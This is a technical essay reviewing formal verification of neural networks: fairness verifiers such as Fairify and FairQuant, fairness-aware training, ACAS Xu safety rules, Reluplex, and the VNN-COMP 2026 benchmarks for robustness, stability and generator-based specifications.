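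Protected attributes can be divided safely by assigning a range to each person separately. If age is divided into ten decades, the solver would check ten combinations in which both people are in the same decade and 45 in which they are not. These 55 queries cover every pair of ages. There are more of them, but each has tighter limits.

FairQuant does something similar for attributes with two values, computing one set of bounds with the attribute at 0 and another with it at 1. In the lender's middle cell, the neuron's sum runs from −2 to 2 for group 0 and from 0 to 4 for group 1. The group 1 sum is never negative, so the second copy of the neuron needs no case split, and the solver has two cases to check instead of four. Fairify could also reduce the number of cases by pruning the two copies of the network separately.

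If a requirement concerns only one input and its output, splitting the input space cannot separate inputs that must be compared. A verifier can therefore split on any feature, and proving the requirement in every cell proves it for the whole space.

### Removing neurons that seem inactive

If the solver reaches no verdict on a cell within 100 seconds, Fairify removes more neurons and tries for another 100 seconds. To choose which neurons to remove, it runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and marks those that never become active as candidates. It then removes each candidate whose magnitude is below the fifth percentile of the other neurons in its layer. The user can change this 5 percent tolerance.

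Biswas and Rajan justify this by comparing the candidates with the other neurons, whose average positive magnitude in the first hidden layer was at least ten times as large. They don't explain how a candidate gets a positive magnitude when no simulated input produced one. They also describe the inputs as coming from the attributes' domain, which could mean the cell or the whole input space. Only the cell makes sense, because if 1,000 inputs were drawn from the whole space and split among 16,000 cells of similar size, only about one cell in 16 would get an input.

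Even if all 1,000 inputs are in the right cell and a neuron is inactive for all of them, we can be 95 percent confident only that it is active for less than about 0.3 percent of the cell. The census cell of 80- to 89-year-olds described above contains about 176 billion combinations of attribute values, and 0.3 percent of that is more than 500 million.

A small change to the lender's network shows how this can produce a false proof. Let y = 1000 × ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1, and take the cell with scores from 0 to 3.01. The neuron is active only for members of group 1 with scores above 3, about 0.17 percent of the cell, so 1,000 random inputs have a 19 percent chance of all missing this region. If Fairify then removes the neuron, the output is −1 for everyone and the solver returns UNSAT. But in the original network, two applicants from different groups who both score 3.005 get outputs of −1 and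 4.

We can check a SAT verdict on the pruned network by running the original network on the pair, but we have no such check for an UNSAT verdict. Biswas and Rajan accept that an UNSAT result may not hold for the original network. They answer that the developer can deploy the pruned network instead, provided it is about as accurate. The proof then applies to the network that makes the decisions.

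This is a reasonable answer for one network, but Fairify produces a different pruned network for each cell. A lender would have to store them all, or at least a list of the removed neurons for each cell, and look up the right one for every applicant. The combined system would be fair if every cell had a proof and both people in each compared pair fell in the same cell, because the same pruned network would then score them both. Cells with a SAT or UNKNOWN verdict have no certified network, so the lender would need another way to decide those applications.

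The accuracy condition is also hard to check cell by cell. Biswas and Rajan calculated the pruned networks' accuracy in each cell and found no loss. The census data contain 32,561 people, an average of about two per cell. If each cell's accuracy is based only on the people in it, that is far too few to detect a change that affects a small share of inputs.

Neither heuristic nor sound pruning uses the requirement, but whether the pruned networks can be deployed does depend on it. For example, an engineer may want a controller's output to change only slightly when its input changes slightly. Two neighbouring cells may have different pruned networks, so the output may jump at the border even if both networks satisfy the requirement inside their own cells. Fairness avoids this problem if the cells meet the condition above, because it then only constrains pairs of people within the same cell.

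This step can be made sound if the verifier bounds how much each removal can change the output. In the cell with scores up to 3.01, the neuron's upper bound is 0.01. In the original lender's network it feeds the output with weight 1, so removing it changes the output by at most 0.01, and an output of −1 cannot become positive. If the weight were 1000, the change could be as large as 10, so the verifier would have to keep the neuron.

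### How the number of cells grows

Sixteen thousand cells are manageable if most of them are easy to verify, but each input we divide multiplies the number of cells. Halving the range of each of the 13 census attributes would give 2¹³ = 8,192 cells. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. That number has 237 digits, so no computer could check the cells one by one, however simple the pruned networks were.

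Fixed cells also waste effort, because Fairify divides the easy parts of the input space as finely as the hard ones. Kim and colleagues criticise this, and their tool, FairQuant, divides a cell only when its bounds can't settle whether the network is fair there. It multiplies the width of each attribute's range by an estimate of how strongly the attribute affects the output, then cuts the attribute with the highest product. In the hiring example, the interview score gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and experience gets 0.24 × 5 = 1.2, so FairQuant cuts the score. It proves the network fair for scores of 4 and 5, which cover 12 of the 30 pairs of applicants. A second cut proves it fair for a score of 3, which covers another six pairs, leaving only scores of 1 and 2 for further work.

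Splitting the input space only when needed avoids creating many cells, but the number of cells can still grow exponentially in the worst case. FairQuant stops after 20 successive cuts, when a cell is about a millionth of the input space. For an image with 784 pixels, 20 cuts would leave at least 764 pixels with their full range of values.

Many image specifications cover only a small box around one image, so pruning can start without any splitting. Each additional pixel still widens the gap between a neuron's lower and upper limits. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image can move by 0.01 in either direction and the weights have an average size of 0.05, the gap for a first-layer neuron is 784 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.78. A neuron whose sum at the original image is 2 stays active throughout the box, while one whose sum is 0.1 may need a case split.

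## What the fairness experiments showed

Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks and reached a verdict on 22 of them. All 22 verdicts were SAT, meaning Fairify found an unfair pair. It proved many individual cells fair, but no whole network. The complete proofs of fairness are for other networks, either small ones trained to be fair or untrained ones with random weights.

### The 25 networks

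Eight of the networks predict whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit (Bank Marketing, BM1 to BM8), five predict whether a borrower is a good credit risk (German Credit, GC1 to GC5), and twelve predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult Census, AC1 to AC12). Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code, and the rest from earlier research on fairness. Their accuracy ranges from 69 to 90 percent. Biswas and Rajan list 10 to 318 neurons per network, but most of these figures include input and output neurons. Kim and colleagues count 9 to 300 hidden neurons in the same networks.

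Each network had a limit of 30 minutes on a four-core computer, and each solver run had a limit of 100 seconds. Fairify decided 19 networks within these limits, whereas Z3 alone had decided one in 30 hours. For the other six, Biswas and Rajan doubled both limits and used smaller cells, and Fairify decided three more.

This is a large improvement, but only at finding violations. A single SAT cell could decide a network, even if Fairify had checked only a few others. Other methods can also find violations with less computation. Kim and colleagues merged two copies of a network and ran α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on the result. It found counterexamples in seconds. Their own tool, FairQuant, found counterexamples in all 25 networks by trying up to ten random applicants in each of many small cells.

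FairQuant's counterexamples also explain why Fairify certified no network as a whole. Every network in the benchmark is unfair in some respect, so no sound verifier could have certified it as a whole. However, the two papers did not always test the same protected attribute. FairQuant tested the German networks for bias by age and the census networks for bias by sex, while the main Fairify results cover sex for the German networks and race for the census networks. The three networks that Fairify never decided may therefore still be fair with respect to sex (GC5) or race (AC7 and AC11).

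### Coverage and partial proofs

Fairify kept checking cells after it had found a violation, so Biswas and Rajan could also report coverage, the share of cells with a SAT or UNSAT verdict. These are some of the results from the 30-minute runs:

| Network | Cells | SAT | UNSAT | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | 510 | 1 | 30 | 6.08% |
| BM6 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 100% |
| GC3 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 100% |
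| GC4 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 100% |
| AC4 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AC9 | 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 4.63% |

No other network reached full coverage, though BM5 came close with 99.61 percent. AC9 had the highest coverage of the twelve census networks, and none of the other eleven reached 1 percent. Across all twelve, Fairify decided 931 of 192,000 cells.

Fairify left many cells undecided largely because it ran out of time. On AC1, it attempted 29 cells and decided 23 of them, taking about 64 seconds per cell. At that rate, one computer would need about 12 days for all 16,000 cells. AC4 was harder, and Fairify decided none of the eight cells it attempted. With smaller cells and more time, it decided 19 of 24, and sound pruning removed an average of 92 percent of the neurons, up from 67 percent.

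Coverage does not measure fairness. GC3 and GC4 both have full coverage, but Fairify found violations in nearly every cell of GC3 and in only two cells of GC4. The number of SAT cells can also exaggerate how unfair a network is, because a single unfair pair makes a cell SAT. When Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on GC3 with age as the protected attribute, it returned SAT for 194 cells and UNSAT for six, so it proved 3 percent of the input space fair. FairQuant proved 58 percent fair, which means that more than half of the input space was fair but lay in cells that also contained a violation.

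A partial proof can still be useful. For applicants in the 199 proved cells of GC4, a lender knows that changing the applicant's sex alone would not change the decision, and it could send everyone else to a human reviewer. The lender would have to count how many applicants need review, because the two SAT cells make up 1 percent of the cells but could contain far more than 1 percent of the applicants.

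Nearly all of Fairify's partial proofs rely only on its sound steps. According to the published figures, Fairify decided 2,886 cells across the 25 networks in the 30-minute runs, and only 48 of these verdicts came after heuristic pruning, the step that is not sound.

### Relaxed and targeted queries

Biswas and Rajan also wrote two relaxed and two targeted queries for each dataset. One relaxed query lets marital status differ freely, and one targeted query covers only people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate.

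Four queries on each of 25 networks gave 100 results: 86 SAT, 14 UNKNOWN and no UNSAT. Fairify returned UNKNOWN on all four queries for GC5, AC7 and AC11, and on two for AC12. The queries required different input constraints but no new method, which is encouraging for other specifications. However, Fairify never proved fairness for everyone a query covered, even when the query covered only part of the population.

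Fairify found more SAT cells with the relaxed queries than with the basic ones, which Biswas and Rajan attribute to the stricter requirement. But the relaxed runs also used smaller cells and a longer time limit, so the counts are not comparable. For BM6, the share of SAT cells fell from 31 percent under the basic definition to 17 percent under the first relaxed query, probably because a smaller cell is less likely to contain a violation.

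### The printed counterexample

Biswas and Rajan print only one unfair pair in full. It comes from AC3, one of the census networks, and consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. The paper describes the two as differing in race, but they seem to differ in sex. It also says that the network classes one as a bad credit risk and the other as a good one, which is a mistake, because the census networks predict income.

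The pair most likely shows bias by sex, because the printed list of limits puts race directly before sex, as the usual column order does. The cell's limits alone don't identify which attribute the ninth number stands for, since the fifth to ninth numbers are all 0 or 1 and would fit marital status, occupation, relationship, race or sex.

If only the description is wrong, the other results are unaffected. If the query itself varied the wrong column, the census results for race are really results for sex. Anyone with the published code could check which column the query varies.

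The pair is also weak evidence of how the network treats typical people, since few 89-year-olds work 59 hours a week. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) makes the related criticism that Fairify and similar tools cannot distinguish between counterexamples, so a developer with a hundred unfair pairs does not know which of them matter most.

### Measuring how much of the input space is fair

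FairQuant reports a percentage instead of a single verdict. Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on all 25 networks, again with 30 minutes per network. The table shows the share of the input space that each tool proved fair.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | 300 | 3.72% | 87.03% | 71 seconds |
| BM5 | 32 | 77.25% | 96.27% | 1 second |
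| GC4 | 10 | 99.00% | 99.65% | 0.3 seconds |
| GC5 | 124 | 0% | 99.80% | 1.2 seconds |
| AC5 | 128 | 0% | 19.12% | 4 minutes |
| AC9 | 12 | 0.64% | 91.13% | 3.5 seconds |

FairQuant never took more than about eight minutes. Its percentages are lower bounds, so at least 19.12 percent of AC5's input space is fair, and the true share may be much higher. The calculation weights every combination of attribute values equally, though Kim and colleagues note that it could use a realistic population instead.

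The FairQuant experiments also included seven networks trained on Compas, a dataset about whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For the largest, which has 10,000 hidden neurons, FairQuant took 101 seconds to classify the entire input space as either fair (97.6 percent) or unfair (2.4 percent). For AC5, a census network with 128 hidden neurons, it left 81 percent undecided. This is probably because the Compas networks have only six inputs and the census networks have 13, so 20 cuts divide the Compas input space much more finely.

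Libra, by Urban and colleagues, also proves fairness for parts of the input space, but its bounds may be too wide, so it can't produce an actual unfair pair. *DeepGemini*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, gets both proofs and counterexamples from Marabou, an SMT-based solver designed for neural networks. Like PyFair, it merges two copies of the network. If Marabou finds an unfair pair in a region, DeepGemini cuts the region in half and checks each part. Choosing at random which attribute to cut often worked as well as the paper's more elaborate strategies.

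Xie and colleagues compared their tool with Libra on Compas networks with 50 to 250 hidden neurons. In 30 minutes, their tool proved an average of 51 percent of the input space fair, while Libra proved 27 percent. Libra spent most of that time on a preliminary analysis of activation patterns. Kim and colleagues report that Libra can take several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons.

Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that an SMT-based solver can prove fairness for a whole subpopulation. They trained 120 networks with 40 to 120 hidden neurons, half on unbiased data and half on biased data, and asked, for example, whether race affects decisions about women under 25. Marabou answered every query, and the average time for each group of ten networks was under four minutes. It proved 43 of the 60 networks trained on unbiased data fair for the people in question, but only six of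 the 60 trained on biased data. Fairify's targeted queries produced no such proof, and the training data may be part of the reason.

### Training networks that a verifier can certify

An ordinary network usually treats some pairs of people unfairly, so a complete proof of fairness usually requires a different network. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) adds a penalty during training for how much the network's output can differ between two people. It then checks the trained network with PeregriNN, a sound and complete verifier, again using two copies of the network. It divides the input space into one cell for each combination of categorical values and reports the share of cells without a violation. It tests both the basic definition of fairness and a stricter version that also covers pairs whose numerical attributes differ slightly.

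| Data and requirement | Accuracy without and with penalty | Cells proved without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compas, basic | 68.30% and 65.08% | 47.22% and 100% |
| Compas, tolerance | 68.30% and 65.08% | 11.14% and 100% |
| Census, basic | 84.55% and 82.33% | 1.77% and 97.86% |
| Census, tolerance | 84.55% and 82.34% | 6.40% and 100% |
| German, tolerance | 75.30% and 73.00% | 8.64% and 95.06% |
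| Law school, tolerance | 87.60% and 79.92% | 6.87% and 51.87% |

The Compas network is the clearest case of a trained network that a verifier has proved fair on its whole input space. It has 40 hidden neurons and loses about three percentage points of accuracy. It puts 66 percent of people in the positive class, compared with 62 percent for the ordinary network, so it did not become fair by classifying everyone the same way.

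A requirement with a tolerance should be harder to satisfy, but in the census experiment what appears to be the same ordinary network satisfies it in 6.40 percent of cells and the basic requirement in 1.77 percent. The two requirements must differ in something else, perhaps the protected attribute. The 100 percent result with a tolerance therefore does not imply that the network that achieved it is also fair under the basic requirement in the table.

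For the German data, Khedr and Shoukry reached 100 percent only with a heavier penalty, which reduced accuracy to 66.33 percent. A network that approved everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 people in the data are good risks, so this proof is of little use to a lender.

Khedr and Shoukry also prove that a network is fair if its penalty reaches zero. But they define the penalty so that it limits the difference between the network's outputs for any two people, similar or not. It can reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same output, so the useful proofs come from the verifier.

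The experiments also included a penalty that applied only to people close to those in the training data. In one experiment on the census data, the verifier found no violations near the training data, but it could prove fairness for only 66 percent of the cells in the whole input space. Violations remained in regions where the training data had few or no people.

Benussi and colleagues had proposed another method in 2022, which uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, to limit how much the output can change between two similar people. This does not guarantee equal decisions, because outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart but fall on opposite sides of a cut-off of 0.5. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) tested networks trained with this method on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Changing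 the attribute changed the decision for between 0.8 and 16.5 percent of the people in the test data. The method is also slow. Khedr and Shoukry report that training a network with a single layer of 100 neurons took nine hours, while their own slowest run took less than 20 minutes.

### Starting from a fair network

Zhang and Sun propose starting with a fair network and keeping it fair during training. They gave Fairify six untrained networks with small random weights, one for each of six datasets. It returned UNSAT for every cell of all six networks, so Fairify can prove a whole network fair. The census network has 124 hidden neurons in five layers, as AC7 does. Fairify checked all 16,000 of its cells in 38 minutes, but got through only 14 cells of AC7 in 30 minutes. The difficulty depends heavily on the weights, which a neuron count does not capture.

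Zhang and Sun make a similar comparison but misread the results for AC7. They write that Fairify took 178 minutes for 21 cells and found violations in 15 of them. Biswas and Rajan report that Fairify took an average of 178 seconds per cell and proved those 15 cells fair.

The six proofs are less impressive than they sound. The untrained census network is right 75.4 percent of the time, about as often as a network that predicts a low income for everyone, which would be fair by definition because it gives everyone the same answer.

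To preserve fairness during training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace people's protected attributes with other values. They choose the probability so that the attribute's effects on the weights should cancel out. They conclude that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair, but their argument has two gaps:

- The cancellation holds on average, and their theorem says only that the updated network is "expected" to be fair. A real training run uses a limited number of random replacements.
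- The argument assumes that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get exactly the same numerical output. Fairify proves only that they get the same decision, so its proof for the untrained network does not establish this assumption.

Changing the protected attribute did not change the decision for anyone in the test data, in any of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. On the census data, accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary training. But testing leaves most of the input space unchecked. Zhang and Sun consider verification after training unnecessary, but running Fairify or FairQuant on the trained networks would directly check their claim.

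A network that never receives the protected attribute meets the basic definition of individual fairness, and no solver is needed to prove it. A new training method should therefore at least be more accurate than such a network. Proofs with a tolerance, such as the one for Compas, are more useful because removing the attribute does not guarantee the property they establish.

An existing network can also be repaired. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) take each person in a set whom the network treats unfairly and compute bounds that cover everyone similar to that person. They then use mixed-integer programming to adjust the last layer until that person and everyone similar get the same decision. The guarantee covers only the people chosen for the repair and those similar to them. Across the whole input space, Ma and colleagues measured an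 average relative improvement in fairness of 93 percent, so some unfair pairs remain.

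## Specifications about a single run of the network

Verifying individual fairness requires two copies of the network because a violation involves two people. Many other requirements concern only one input and its output, so one copy is enough. They have the form "if the input lies in this region, the output must satisfy these inequalities", like the rule that the lender must approve everyone with a score of at least 7. Researchers were verifying specifications of this kind several years before Fairify, starting with rules for aircraft.

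### A collision-avoidance rule

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. The system was designed around a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As Katz and colleagues describe, engineers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs:

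- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

Two other quantities determine which network to use: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

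Rule 3 covers a head-on approach. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The counterexample query is:

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960
- the five scores equal the network's outputs for these inputs
- the score for "clear of conflict" is at most as high as each of the other four

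Rules that require a particular advisory need an "or" in the last line. Rule 5, for example, requires "strong right" when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, so the network violates it if any of the other four advisories has a lower score than "strong right".

The numerical bounds for rule 3 cover fewer cases than its description in words. Angles are in radians and run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 allows headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly head-on. Rule 3 does not cover an intruder one degree to the other side, where ψ is about −3.12. Rule 7 covers distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Rule 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that space.

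A proof of rule 3 also concerns only one advisory at one moment. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. To prove that aircraft following the advice do not collide, a verifier would also have to model how they move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that did this for the lookup table.

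### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

In 2017, general-purpose solvers could not handle networks of this size. Katz and colleagues tried four SMT solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Z3, the solver that Fairify uses, solved none of them, and the best of the others solved two. Katz and colleagues attribute these results to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their slow exact arithmetic. Fairify's pruning might have helped Z3.

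Their own solver, Reluplex, answered each of the eight queries in 2 to 93 seconds. It treats a neuron's sum and its output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation between them, and repairs the violations one by one. For example, a query on the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), might be to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1.

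1. All variables start at 0. This makes y too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's sum is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should.

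Everything is now consistent, and Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5 without splitting any cases. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the neurons' bounds during the search. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to fix all the others as active or inactive. Fairify's interval pruning uses similar bounds, but computes them only once, before the search.

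Reluplex still took hours or days to check some of the ACAS Xu rules. The table compares its times with the VNN-COMP 2026 times of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List. Ladner and colleagues number the competition's instances without naming the rules, but the verdicts are consistent with the instances being ordered by rule and network.

| Rule | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
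|---|---|---|
| 1: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 if the intruder is distant and slow | 41 networks proved in 2.7 hours on average, 4 timeouts | 45 networks proved, under 3 seconds each |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" in a head-on approach | 42 networks proved in 11 minutes on average | same 42 proved, at most 3.3 seconds each |
| 5: "strong right" if the intruder is close and approaching from the left | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
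| 6: "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | timeout | violated, found in 1.8 seconds |

PyRAT had a graphics processor and its times exclude start-up, so better algorithms do not explain the whole difference in speed. The competition had 186 ACAS Xu instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools decided all of them: PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new verifier written with an AI coding assistant.

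The best tools in 2026 combined bound propagation with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, used bound propagation without splitting, plus a search for counterexamples, and decided 92 of the 186 instances. The approach behind SMT solvers also remains competitive. NeuralSAT, which follows the design of solvers such as Z3, decided 183. Marabou, by members of the Reluplex team, did not take part in 2026, but it came third of eight tools in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

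The 186 instances consist of 139 proofs and 47 violations, but few of the violations clearly point to a fault in a network:

- **Rules 3 and 4 (six violations).** Each rule fails only on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. In those networks, the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds, so "clear of conflict" can be reasonable advice even with an intruder directly ahead.
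- **Rule 2 (39 violations).** This rule forbids giving "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found many of these violations in 2017 but later judged them acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. That explanation doesn't fit five of the 39, in which the previous advisory was itself "clear of conflict".
- **Rules 7 and 8 (two violations).** The violation of rule 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

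The two sets of results also differ slightly on rule 2. For the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, they reported 35 violations and one proof, while the 2026 results show 34 violations and two proofs. One of the 2017 counterexamples may have resulted from a rounding error, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee of soundness.

### Robustness around one input

Local robustness requires that small changes to a given input do not change the network's decision. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if every x′ with

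|xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ δ for each i

gets the same label as x. The allowed inputs form a box centred on x. The query asks for an input in this box that gets a different label. A single δ for a distance and an angle makes sense only after rescaling the inputs to comparable units.

Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one ACAS Xu network with five values of δ. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. The size of the box can therefore affect proof time as much as the size of the network does. For another input, Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 but proved robustness at 0.025. Repeating the query with values in between would narrow down the largest δ at which the network is robust around that input.

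The same query can check fairness for one known applicant. The lender's network, y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1, gives a member of group 0 with a score of 7 an output of 1, so the lender approves. We can ask whether the lender would refuse anyone, from either group, whose score is within 0.5 of 7. The lowest such score is 6.5, which gives an output of at least 0.5, so the answer is UNSAT. With a tolerance of 1, the solver can find a member of group 0 with a score of 6, whom the lender refuses because the output is 0.

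Each proof covers only a box around one input. Proofs for a hundred images guarantee nothing about the next image unless it falls into one of the boxes. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people still verify image networks this way because there is usually no mathematical definition of a realistic image, so specifications approximate the set of realistic images by small regions around known ones. Global robustness, which covers all inputs at once, needs two copies of the network.

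### If-then rules for machine parts

For some networks, engineers can state what the output should be over a range of inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed three such networks to VNN-COMP. The networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from sensor readings taken over time. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule.

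An if-then rule gives each reading xᵢ a range and requires the estimate y to stay within limits:

if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, then L ≤ y ≤ U

The query keeps the input ranges and adds "y < L or y > U". For example, a hypothetical rule could require the estimated life to be between 0 and 50 flight hours if a bearing's vibration stays in the top tenth of its range throughout the period. It could catch a network that overestimates the life of a failing part.

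The benchmark also contains local robustness and local monotonicity specifications. In the robustness specifications, between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Of the benchmark's 62 instances, 45 are proved and 17 are violated, and seven tools decided all of them. Ladner and colleagues do not give separate results for the if-then rules.

The networks take between 400 and 800 input values. If a rule lets all of them vary, that is far too many for Fairify's fixed grid, as it is with MNIST images.

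Separate ranges for each sensor also allow impossible combinations, such as a high temperature in a pump that has not been running, just as Fairify's bounds allow applicants who could not exist. These combinations can produce uninformative violations, but they do not weaken a proof. A proof can be worthless, though, if the limits L and U are so far apart that almost any estimate would fall between them.

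### Joining other networks to the one under test

Ranges of inputs and inequalities on outputs cannot directly express requirements such as "the drone becomes stable" or "a slanted 7 is still a 7". However, part of the specification can itself be a network. One network g can produce the inputs to the network f that we want to verify, and another network h can evaluate its outputs:

z → g → f → h

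The solver searches a simple box for a z that makes h return a forbidden value. If all three are ReLU networks, their combination is too, so the solver needs no new method. PyFair's merged network applies the same idea to fairness.

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, on six benchmarks built this way.

| Benchmark | What the combined network includes | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
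|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | a drone's movement and a measure of stability | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| cersyve | a controlled system's movement and a safety certificate | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | a generator of slanted digits | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | a generator of camera images and a simpler version of the controller | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN | an image generator and a network that estimates distances | 8 | 12 | 1 |
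| ml4acopf | the physical constraints of a power grid | 62 | 6 | 1 |

LinearizeNN and ml4acopf include extra calculations partly because of gaps in the first version of VNN-LIB. The LinearizeNN specification compares an aircraft controller's output with a linear function of its inputs. VNN-LIB could not express this, so the designers passed the inputs through to the output layer. VNN-LIB also did not support the sines and cosines in the ml4acopf constraints, so the designers built them into the network. A mistake in these additions would change the specification, just as a mistake in a query would.

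### Stability and safety over time

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark checks whether a network controlling a small drone (a simplified, two-dimensional quadrotor) guides it to a target state. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. Let u(x) be the controller's command in state x, and let d be the function that computes the next state. The query, in its simplest form, is

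c₁ < V(x) < c₂ and V(d(x, u(x))) ≥ V(x)

A solution is a state from which the drone does not get closer to the target, as measured by V. The limits c₁ and c₂ restrict the search to a ring around the target. The ring must exclude the target, because V is already zero there and cannot decrease. Although V appears twice, x is the only free input, because it determines the next state.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances, with time limits of about half a minute each on average. The next best tool, NNV, decided nine, all of them violations. The 12 violations mean that the required decrease fails somewhere in those rings, so "80 of 80" counts decisions and does not mean that the controller passed every check.

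In this benchmark, d is also a trained network. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a shallow ReLU network that approximates the drone's motion, whereas earlier work used general nonlinear equations. The proof therefore applies to the real drone only if the approximation is good enough. For example, suppose a one-dimensional system has a controller that halves the distance x to the target at every step, and V(x) = |x|. In the model, V always decreases. If wind that is missing from the model adds 0.1 at every step, a system at x = 0.1 moves to 0.15, and V increases.

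Farther from the target, V still decreases despite this error. For example, the system moves from x = 0.3 to 0.25. An engineer can allow for the error by requiring V to decrease by more than the model's inaccuracy could increase it. This requires a reliable bound on the inaccuracy, which the verifier cannot provide if it only has access to the model.

The cersyve benchmark concerns safety certificates, which are networks that mark each state of a controlled system as safe or unsafe. The verifier has to prove two properties for every state in a bounded region:

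- No state marked safe breaks the system's constraints, for example by putting a vehicle off the road.
- From every state marked safe, the controller's next action leads to another state marked safe.

If the system starts in a state marked safe, the second property keeps it in such states, and the first ensures that it never breaks a constraint there. A query about one step is therefore enough to prove safety for any number of steps. This holds only if the certificate does not mark as safe any state the system can reach outside the checked region, because the proof does not cover what happens after that.

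Three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding violations in the other six. The benchmark supplies two certificates for each control task, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. Ladner and colleagues do not say which certificates failed, but the even split would be consistent with only the fine-tuned ones passing.

These proofs also depend on the model of the system. Some of the tasks have nonlinear dynamics, which the combined networks can only approximate because they contain just ReLUs and linear operations. The model moves in discrete time steps, and the proofs do not cover what the system does between them.

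### Changes produced by a generator

Local robustness describes slanted digits poorly. Slanting a 7 can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a box that allows this change needs δ = 1 and so contains every possible image.

The distribution-shift benchmark, which the Marabou team proposed, instead uses a generator to describe slanting. The generator takes an MNIST image and a few numbers that control the change, and produces a slanted version for the classifier. The image is fixed, and the solver searches for control numbers that make the classifier fail. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the image's pixels and eight are control numbers. Halving the range of each control number gives 256 cells, so dividing the input space becomes practical again.

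Six tools decided all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding violations in the other eight. The network also contains sigmoid functions. Biswas and Rajan could remove the sigmoid at the end of their networks, but a sigmoid that produces pixel values partway through a calculation has to stay. A solver that only splits ReLU neurons into active and inactive cases can't handle it exactly, so verifiers use upper and lower bounds on its curve.

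A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce from the allowed control numbers. If people slant their 7s in ways that the generator never learned, the proof does not cover those 7s. The generator may also produce distorted images that nobody would write, and a violation may be one of these. Unlike a violation in ACAS Xu, though, it is an image that a person can look at and judge.

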